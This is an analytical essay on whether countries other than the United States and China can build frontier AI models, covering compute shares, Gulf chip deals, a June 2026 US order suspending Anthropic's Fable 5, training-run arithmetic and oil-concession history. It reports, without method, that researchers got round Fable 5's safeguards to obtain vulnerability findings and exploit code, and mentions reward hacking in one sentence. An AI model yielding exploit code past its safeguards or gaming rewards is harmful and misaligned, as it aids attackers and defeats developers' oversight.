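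*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures AI data-centre capacity in electrical power instead of chips. It puts 67% of identified capacity in the United States in 2024, and 73% in 2030 if companies carry out the plans they have disclosed. China comes second in 2030 with 2.5 gigawatts and Britain third with 1.4. The count must leave out most of the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi, or the United Arab Emirates would rank second. Including the whole campus would lower the American share to about two-thirds, the same as in 2024. China's plans may be undercounted too, because the figures rely on public disclosure.

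Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute by location** | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
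| **New compute by location** | First half of 2026 | 78% | No separate figure | 何 |
| **Supercomputer performance** | March 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| **Planned power capacity** | 2030 | 73% | 5% | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* |
| **Compute by owner** | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |

The Gulf deals are small on this scale. The draft terms for the UAE, the largest of them, would have brought in 1.5 million chips by the end of 2027, equal to 5 million to 7.5 million H100s. Stanford HAI's 2026 index put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and that total tripled in 2025. The UAE would host 3% to 5% of the world's compute if the total tripled again in both 2026 and 2027, or 7% to 11% if it doubled in both years. Four-fifths of the UAE's chips would go to American companies.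 G42's share over three years, 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Why the gap might grow

OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 it used about half of this to run its products and half for research and development. Fees from around a billion users help pay for the chips on which the company develops its next model, so a foreign government that subscribes helps fund its supplier's lead. Epoch AI also points out that the top laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not yet use much of the world's compute, so they have room to use more.

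Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 cost $7 billion. If the trend continued, the leader in June 2030 would cost $200 billion, almost six times as much as the European gigafactory plan, and would need 9 gigawatts of power. They expect power to be the main constraint, and think companies may work around it by splitting a training run across several sites. That would be an opening for the Gulf, which has spare energy, though an American company could place part of a run in Abu Dhabi without turning the UAE into a developer.

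Using AI to speed up AI research could make a lead much harder to close. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and its newest model lets its researchers work three times as fast. Over the next six months, it makes 18 months of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes six. The rival can match that speed only with an equally good model, and the leader decides when to sell its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Nobody has shown that research would speed up so much, and experiments still take time and chips. But if chips became the limit, the companies with the most chips would gain the most.

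Leading countries can also keep their best models, or the chips to run them, at home. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production has become the main limit on building data centres. It concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage and more reason to direct each chip to its most valuable use. A national company in the Gulf that wants chips for its own first large training run could have to wait behind most other buyers.

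China's place at the frontier is less secure than America's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On these numbers alone, one would expect only the United States to remain at the frontier.

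Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of the American ones. That gives some support to the multipolar view, because it suggests that a developer can stay near the frontier with far less than the American share of compute. But China's 10% is more than half of what all countries except the United States and China have together, and Chinese companies can draw on it under one government. The other countries have spread their compute thinly and use little of it for large models. In a chart that Dror Poleg published in August 2026 from Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute.

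### The Atlas Institute's case

Tristan Low (2025) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly*, written for the Atlas Institute, that the most important layers of the AI industry are closed to smaller countries. A single chip factory often costs more than $10 billion, and the big cloud companies planned to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. American companies gather data from English speakers worldwide, and Chinese companies from 1.4 billion people at home. These layers reinforce one another as the companies grow. Low concludes that "there will likely not be a multipolar AI world anytime soon."

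Low's argument from cost is better than his argument from data. If a large population were decisive, India and the European Union, which both have more people than the United States, would have frontier developers by now. But cost is a weaker barrier for the Gulf states, which he does not discuss, than for the countries he has in mind.

Gökhan Ereli, an analyst at the think tank TRENDS, reaches much the same conclusion from Abu Dhabi, the city that has gained most from the chip deals. In *The Compute Hierarchy* (2026), he regards frontier training as beyond any middle power working alone. He recommends "targeted autonomy in selected layers", such as domestic clusters for running models, and smaller models that suit local languages and legal systems. He thinks aligning with one power for guaranteed access solves the immediate problem but deepens dependence.

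Low's model for other countries is Singapore, which cannot lead in chips or compute but has made itself a neutral place to work. Google and Meta have research centres there, and so do Alibaba and Huawei. This role is valuable when the frontier is concentrated in two countries, but staying neutral has become harder since Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and its companies came under the new American licence requirements.

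### Forethought's advice to middle powers

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, takes the argument furthest. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in American data centres under American law, and thinks the United States might then produce 99% of the world's output. He expects middle powers to be "left in the dust" by default, and he advises them not to attempt a frontier programme because catching up would be very hard.

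In his view, America's allies, mainly Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, should use America's need for them as leverage, because the United States cannot be sure of beating China without them. In return for their help, they should insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They can strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and using so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive.

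Davidson thinks access may be enough because earning money from AI requires combining it with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several companies sell similar models and undercut one another, much of the gain will go to the buyers. This considerably softens his forecast. Middle powers fall far behind if they lose access, or if the AI companies keep most of the profits.

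Under Davidson's plan, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington refused them its best models. He admits that few politicians would consider this today. He also proposes that the allies later gain the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks its word. As a second line of defence, he says they should press for superintelligence that refuses to help any country crush them. He concedes that a truly binding version would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, and would be very hard to verify.

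The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the plan. A government that carried it out would give up the best models for ones that trail by months, from a supplier that has reportedly also considered limiting foreign access. Washington could respond by stopping chip exports long before new customers in China replaced the lost trade. The Gulf states cannot make this threat because they produce none of the equipment that the United States needs, though they can offer money, electricity and land.

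Readers of the essay raised other problems. One argued that most middle powers are poorly placed to build data centres on a large scale. Another pointed out that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still British companies, which a desperate British government could take over. A third asked whether middle powers would bargain together or separately. The Gulf states, at least, have bargained separately, and G42, Humain and Qai now have different terms and deadlines.

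### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

A US export control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two Anthropic models, including Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and the directive gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping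 US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

The cause, made public later, was that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability they could have bought from a company in Beijing.

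Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said it was temporarily limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned that day only for US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve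 Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic did not formally need approval, because the president's executive order of 2 June had made government vetting of new models voluntary.

### What foreign customers learned

Foreign customers learned that they could lose access to the best American models within hours, without a stated reason and regardless of their government's relations with Washington. The order applied equally to a British engineer in San Francisco and a Chinese engineer in Shanghai. When access returned, American organisations got the stronger model first.

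The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the episode as the arrival of a "kill switch" that people had often warned about in the preceding months. It cited two milder precedents: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The Council suspected that the order was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from training their own models on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's later account does not support that, but the Council wrote within days of the order, when Washington had explained almost nothing.

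The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers agreed on the warning but disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that France's Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the data centres and electricity for anyone else to do better. Like Davidson, Röttger accepts that the frontier will stay elsewhere and asks how to buy from it safely.

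The episode's importance is easy to overstate. It lasted 19 days and hurt American customers as well. People could still use Anthropic's earlier models and its competitors' models, so the order set foreign companies back a few months but didn't cut them off from AI. Anthropic was losing sales, so it had a strong reason to get the order lifted. But a longer ban would hurt foreign customers much more, particularly if models were improving faster by then.

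The order could even have helped other countries build AI developers of their own. Many engineers at American AI companies are foreign nationals, and the French Council saw a chance for European, Canadian and Asian laboratories to recruit those barred by the restrictions from using their own employers' models. The Council acknowledged that few laboratories in France could offer them work at the frontier.

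### Whether hosting brings bargaining power

According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, foreign governments and companies "will think twice" before restricting a region's access to models if that region owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Ereli likewise thinks that hosting compute gives middle powers bargaining power. Davidson adds that capacity abroad would help AI companies resist pressure from their own government, so the companies may want hosting deals as much as the hosts do.

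Hosting data centres did not protect anyone's access to Fable 5 in June. Emirati users lost it at the same moment as everyone else, even though Microsoft already had more than 21,000 advanced chips in the UAE. The French Council had written that data centres on French soil might provide leverage in negotiations but could not prevent a cut-off.

This leverage works mainly on the company. If Abu Dhabi closed a campus, Microsoft would lose capacity that it could not quickly replace while chips are scarce, and it would complain loudly in Washington. The Commerce Department would lose nothing and could refuse the next shipment. Hosting also becomes riskier as it succeeds. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, as Iran did with drones in the UAE and Bahrain.

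A host country that bargains well can get more chips, lower prices and perhaps a promise of access. To become a developer, it would need a different kind of concession, such as a large block of chips that it could use for its own training runs and that Washington could not take back.

### How this differs from two blocs

In both outcomes the United States and China build the frontier models. The outcomes differ in what a third country may do and in what it gains from loyalty.

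If the frontier stays in the United States and China without two blocs forming, a hospital group in Jakarta can rent an American model for research, run a Chinese one on its own servers for patient records, and change either choice the next year. If two blocs formed, Indonesia's alignment would determine which models the group could use, perhaps through a ban on Chinese software or a refusal of American licences. The Indonesian government would have more to lose by staying neutral, but also more to gain by joining a bloc, because a bloc leader has to look after its members.

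The June order did the opposite, since it made no exception for members of Pax Silica. A month earlier, a Japanese ministry might have thought that signing with Washington secured its supply of models. After the order, it had good reason to keep a Chinese or domestic alternative ready, and each government that does so makes exclusive blocs a little less likely.

The next emergency order will help show whether the United States and its allies are acting as a bloc. If the Commerce Department again bars all foreign nationals, allies will learn that the frontier belongs to one country and that they are its customers. If it exempts the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, members will have a benefit that outsiders cannot get, as they would in a bloc.

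## Whether chips are enough to build a frontier model

The three views disagree about what happens once a country has its chips, can keep them through the next emergency order and may use them as it likes. If chips are the main thing that middle powers lack, the deals should produce new developers within a few years. If developers also need much else, the deals will mostly add data centres. Analysts who expect blocs can accept either answer, as long as Washington and Beijing are the only sources of whatever is missing.

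### How long a training run takes

The length of a run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the cluster completes in a day. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, could do 10^20 a second. Chips spend time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs. If the run uses 35% of the cluster's capacity, or 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, the cluster completes about 3 × 10^24 operations in a day of 86,400 seconds, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 33 days. The same run would take 58 days at 20% use and 23 days at 50%.

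Newer chips are faster. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts their combined computing power at 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. With 100,000 chips of that speed, the same run takes 13 days. If Nvidia's GB300 is also worth 2.5 H100s, the 35,000 that Washington first licensed for G42 could finish the run in about 38 days.

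By this calculation, the Gulf's national companies will have enough chips for a 10^26 run. Whether that is large enough for a frontier model depends on how much compute the leading developers use, which they rarely disclose.

### How much compute Claude models needed

The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by his OpenAI counterpart, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace their work by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training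 with OpenAI's* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure covers all stages of training. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Both numbers are rough, and Kaplan's disclosure led Nesov to halve his estimate for some earlier Claude models.

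| Cluster, at 35% use | 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26 (Nesov's figure for Fable 5) | 1.5 × 10^27 (his guess for the next model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000 H100s** | 33 days | 99 days | 496 days |
| **100,000 newer chips** | 13 days | 40 days | 198 days |
| **35,000 newer chips** (G42's first licence) | 38 days | 113 days | 567 days |

Using only the chips covered by its first licence, G42 could complete a training run as large as most of Anthropic's 2026 runs in five or six weeks. A run of the size Nesov expects next would take more than a year and a half, and the chips would be out of date before it finished.

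### What the final run leaves out

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development therefore took at least $4.5 billion. A 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 79 million H100-hours, which would cost about $160 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. One such run would have been under 4% of the research and development spending, and ten would have been about a third.

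Leading AI companies' spending on compute is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. At $2 per chip per hour, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100s for three months. That is roughly twice G42's whole share under the draft UAE terms, and that share would not fully arrive until the end of 2027.

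Much of this compute goes on finding out which ideas work. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi with as many good researchers as Anthropic but a tenth of the research compute would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of Anthropic's pace. It would need about six and a half times as many researchers to keep up. The exponents are a modelling choice rather than a measurement, but any formula of this kind gives a similar result as long as neither input can fully replace the other.

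AI can supply research labour, and the evaluation group METR estimated that it caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that much of the gain came from extra compute, which a company has good reason to buy for experiments when its researchers work faster. If that is right, AI assistants will not make up for a small country's lack of chips.

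Small experiments can also mislead. Many improvements to algorithms have little effect or even do harm in small runs and help only in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his made-up example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that could run only the small test would probably drop the idea.

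Some evidence is more encouraging for small laboratories. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. But Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that researchers can still find many useful ideas with little compute.

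Reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, depends more on staff. The model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. Gains like these are one reason companies stopped making each pretraining run much larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how reinforcement learning for a time gave comparable improvements at a tiny fraction of the cost.

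A lab has to make or obtain the tasks and marking schemes, together called environments. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心, and a single badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. Few people have already made these mistakes at scale, and most of them work for a handful of companies.

Models also need more and more data. In open-weight models, training data per active parameter has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Recent models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as the standard 2022 rule recommended. When good human text runs short, developers have models write more text, which takes more chips.

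Finally, a developer also needs chips to serve its customers. A national company that used its whole cluster for a 33-day training run would have no chips left to serve the model it already sells. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

The distribution of chips today also suggests that chips alone are not enough to build a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Most chips were either at companies and institutions that build no frontier model or doing other work at companies that do, such as choosing which posts to show people. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, and his company xAI trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, more than almost anyone else had used at the time.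 But neither company is part of what Nathan Benaich calls the three-lab race.

### Twenty middle powers and the 10^26 line

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, by 30 July 2026. It relies on outside estimates of training compute. The paper mainly compares the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria, that influence how companies sell and use AI but host no frontier developer.

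None of the twenty jurisdictions had such a company, partly because the researchers would have excluded any that did. Their classification of the two hardest cases, France and Canada, is more informative. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below the threshold.

Going by Kaplan's figures, this is a poor test of who is at the frontier, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would fail it too. Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute beside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

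| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| **Grok 4** | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| **GPT-5** | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

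Grok 4 is estimated to have used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about a ninetieth of the compute. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the differences are too large for modest errors to matter.

On these estimates, the two Chinese models are far below 10^26, so the threshold that excludes France and Canada would also exclude China. Schwab and colleagues, however, treat China as one of the two places where companies build frontier models. Newer Chinese models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have crossed the threshold.

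A rule that only counts operations also fails to distinguish 8-bit arithmetic from 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower but more precise. Nesov notes that older chips run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, while Nvidia's new Rubin chips run it 4.4 times as fast. A developer using 8-bit numbers can therefore complete many more operations on the same hardware.

New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. The lower threshold would cover more Claude models and might also cover Mistral or Cohere, though their models would be no more capable than before.

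Comparing what models can do is a better test, and the result for middle powers is the same, since no company from a third country is among the leaders in the main rankings. But the explanation is different, because small training runs are not the reason Mistral and Cohere are behind. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat the Kimi K2.5 run in two days.

### Falling prices and the open-weight lag

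Frontier capabilities soon become cheap. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a service that costs a health ministry $1 million to run this year would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

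The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls at very different rates depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of these costs, cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to 24.5-fold on another set of mathematics problems. An older Epoch AI estimate for the price per token ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. All of these figures are for using a model rather than developing one.

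Open-weight models follow the best closed models closely. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. That four-month gap is about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on some skills, and Epoch AI put it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and six to seven months for hacking in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The trend is unclear, since Semafor described a closing gap in August, while the gap on Epoch AI's overall measure had widened slightly since the previous year.

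The open models are also good enough to matter commercially. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Smaller models spread even more widely, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

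Comparisons between released models understate the leaders' advantage, because the leaders use their newest models internally first. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. That lead is almost as large as the average gap between open and closed models. A foreign developer that matched the best public models could still be several months behind what Anthropic's own researchers were using.

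### Why last year's model does not make a developer

A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the finished model but not the training data, the environments, the failed experiments or the people who learned from them, all of which it would need to build a successor.

Falling costs help the leaders too, since they can adopt any cheaper method a follower finds. The price of a given capability can therefore fall sharply while followers stay just as many months behind, which is roughly what the measurements show. A follower closes the gap only if it improves faster than the leaders, who have more research compute.

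Cheap models give followers some advantages. Open models can add to a small laboratory's research labour by writing code and running experiments, though the same chips then have to run both the models and the experiments. A developer can also skip pretraining by starting from downloaded weights and spending its compute on reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models show how far a developer can improve without a better pretraining result. Saudi Arabia or Canada could get a strong model for its hospitals or ministries this way at a modest cost. However, the method requires good starting weights, and these become outdated. If developers stopped releasing new weights, a country that relied on them could continue for a model generation or so and would then have to do its own pretraining.

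For many governments that is an acceptable risk. A ministry that wants to translate documents or read X-rays does not need the best model in the world, and a delay of four to seven months does it little harm. The delay matters much more in cyber defence, where an attacker may already have the better model, and in AI research itself if the leaders' models are speeding up their work. The US government is also most likely to restrict access for these uses.

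### Results that would favour each view

The strongest evidence for the multipolar view would be if a company outside the United States and China trained a model from scratch, on chips its government could keep, and was at most about four months behind the best public model. The company would have to do this at least twice, because a single success could depend on a borrowed method or on training data copied from a leader's model. Doing it with a few tens of thousands of chips would greatly strengthen the evidence, because it would show that a middle power did not need to match the leaders' research budgets.

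Delivering the Gulf's chips would test the view that the frontier stays concentrated. If G42 and Qai received their full allotments and their best models were no closer to the leaders by the end of 2028, chips would not have been the main obstacle. A widening gap between Chinese and American models would also support the view that the frontier stays concentrated, because China has more compute than any middle power and more experience using it.

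The bloc view would be more plausible if middle powers could build strong models only with a superpower's help. Washington might give signatories of the San Francisco Declaration early access to the best American models for their own research, or Beijing might reserve the weights of new Chinese models for members of WAICO. If a Japanese laboratory reached the frontier with that kind of help, it would be evidence for blocs, even if the laboratory owned every chip it used.

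## What oil concessions did to alliances

A national company that trained one good model would need new chips to train the next, so its prospects depend partly on whether a partner country stays dependent on the power that supplies its chips. People who expect such dependence to fade usually cite oil. In 1901 the Shah of Iran sold the oil rights to most of his country for £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16% of the profits. By the mid-1970s Middle Eastern governments owned most of their oil and set its price, but Arab Gulf governments still rely on American protection.

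### Iran and Iraq before 1950

An oil concession gave a company the sole right to look for oil in a defined area for a fixed number of years. The company bore the risk of finding nothing. If it found oil, it could sell the oil as it liked in return for set payments to the government.

In 1901 William Knox D'Arcy, an English investor, bought an oil concession in Iran. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran*, the 60-year concession left out five northern provinces to avoid offending Russia, and British diplomats supported D'Arcy to counter Russian influence. His drillers struck oil in 1908. To secure fuel for the Royal Navy, the British government paid £2.2 million in 1914 for 51% of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which had taken over the concession.

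Iran received 16% of the company's profits, but the company calculated those profits itself. It left out the earnings of its foreign subsidiaries and deducted the discount it gave the navy. In 1931, during the Depression, its profits fell by about 36% and Iran's payment fell by 76%. Reza Shah cancelled the concession the next year. A new one in 1933 gave Iran a fixed sum per ton plus a fifth of dividends above a threshold, and cut the area by about 80%, but it was to run until 1993. Iran's income still depended on decisions in London about taxes and dividends. In 1947 the British government collected £16.8 million in tax from the company, while Iran received £7.1 million in all.

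Iraq did worse. At the San Remo conference of 1920, Britain and France agreed that Iraqi investors could hold up to 20% of any company developing Iraq's oil. The Turkish Petroleum Company, a consortium of foreign firms, refused to let them in despite pressure from the British government, according to the Library of Congress's Country Studies. In 1925 the consortium obtained a 75-year concession for a flat fee per ton. In 1928 Anglo-Persian, Shell, a French company and a group of American companies took just under 24% each, and the dealmaker Calouste Gulbenkian kept 5%.

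The partners also renewed a promise, known as the Red Line Agreement, not to seek oil separately in the former Ottoman Empire. Some of them had plenty of oil elsewhere and preferred to leave Iraq's in the ground. Drillers found a large field in 1927, but Iraq exported little until 1938. A rival group offered better terms in 1932, ran short of money, and sold out to the consortium in 1941.

### The 50/50 split in Saudi Arabia

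Standard Oil of California was outside the Red Line Agreement, and in 1933 it outbid the consortium for a Saudi concession, according to Global Policy Forum. The concession brought King Abdulaziz money, and *King 'Abd al-'Aziz' Negotiations with Concessionaire Oil Companies*, by Abdulaziz bin Salman, also credits him with balancing Britain's dominance in the Gulf by bringing in Americans. The writer is a Saudi prince and oil official with reason to stress his grandfather's foresight, but the American presence did offset British dominance.

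By 1950 the American company, renamed Aramco, had invested $400 million and raised output 46-fold in a decade. That November the king decreed an income tax that would take half its profits. Aramco's lawyers argued for two months that this broke the 1933 agreement before the company accepted an even split. Time magazine put the Saudi share for 1950 at $90 million, compared with $60 million under the old royalty. An Aramco executive confidentially told the US diplomat Funkhouser that the share was higher, at $110 million out of $220 million (*Memorandum of Conversation*, 1951).

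The US Treasury bore much of the cost, because Aramco could subtract its Saudi tax from its American tax. According to Petrini (2014) in *Public Interest, Private Profits*, the State Department had encouraged this solution because it worried about relations with Saudi Arabia. Other American companies in the region soon made similar deals. Byroade (1953), in *Proposed Treasury Action on Auditing Aramco Tax Statements*, estimated that about $200 million a year was moving from the Treasury to Middle Eastern governments. The US government was in effect paying for good relations without asking Congress for money. In 1951 it also reached agreements with Saudi Arabia on using the Dhahran airfield and on military aid, according to the State Department's *United States relations with Saudi Arabia*.

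### The obsolescing bargain

In *Time*'s view, Aramco gave way partly because it had nearly finished developing the fields. The economist Raymond Vernon later generalized this as the "obsolescing bargain" in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host has to offer generous terms. Once the company has sunk its capital in the host country, it can no longer threaten to leave, and the host asks for more.

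Suppose a company will build an oilfield only if it expects $20 million a year, which covers the capital and the risk of dry wells. After building the field, it would rather keep pumping for $5 million a year than leave. The host country can therefore take up to $15 million more a year without losing production. It can also train its own engineers in the meantime, which makes the company's departure less of a threat.

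The theory assumes that the host no longer needs much from the company. When the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in developing countries in the 1980s, he did not find companies steadily losing power in the same way, because manufacturers could keep bringing in new technology that the host wanted. The host also needs customers, as Iran found after it nationalized its oil industry in 1951.

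### Iran's nationalisation and the 1953 coup

Iranian politicians wanted the 50/50 profit split that Venezuela had already won. In 1949 the company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, offered a higher royalty instead, and parliament never approved it. In March 1951 parliament voted to nationalise the industry, and a month later Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister.

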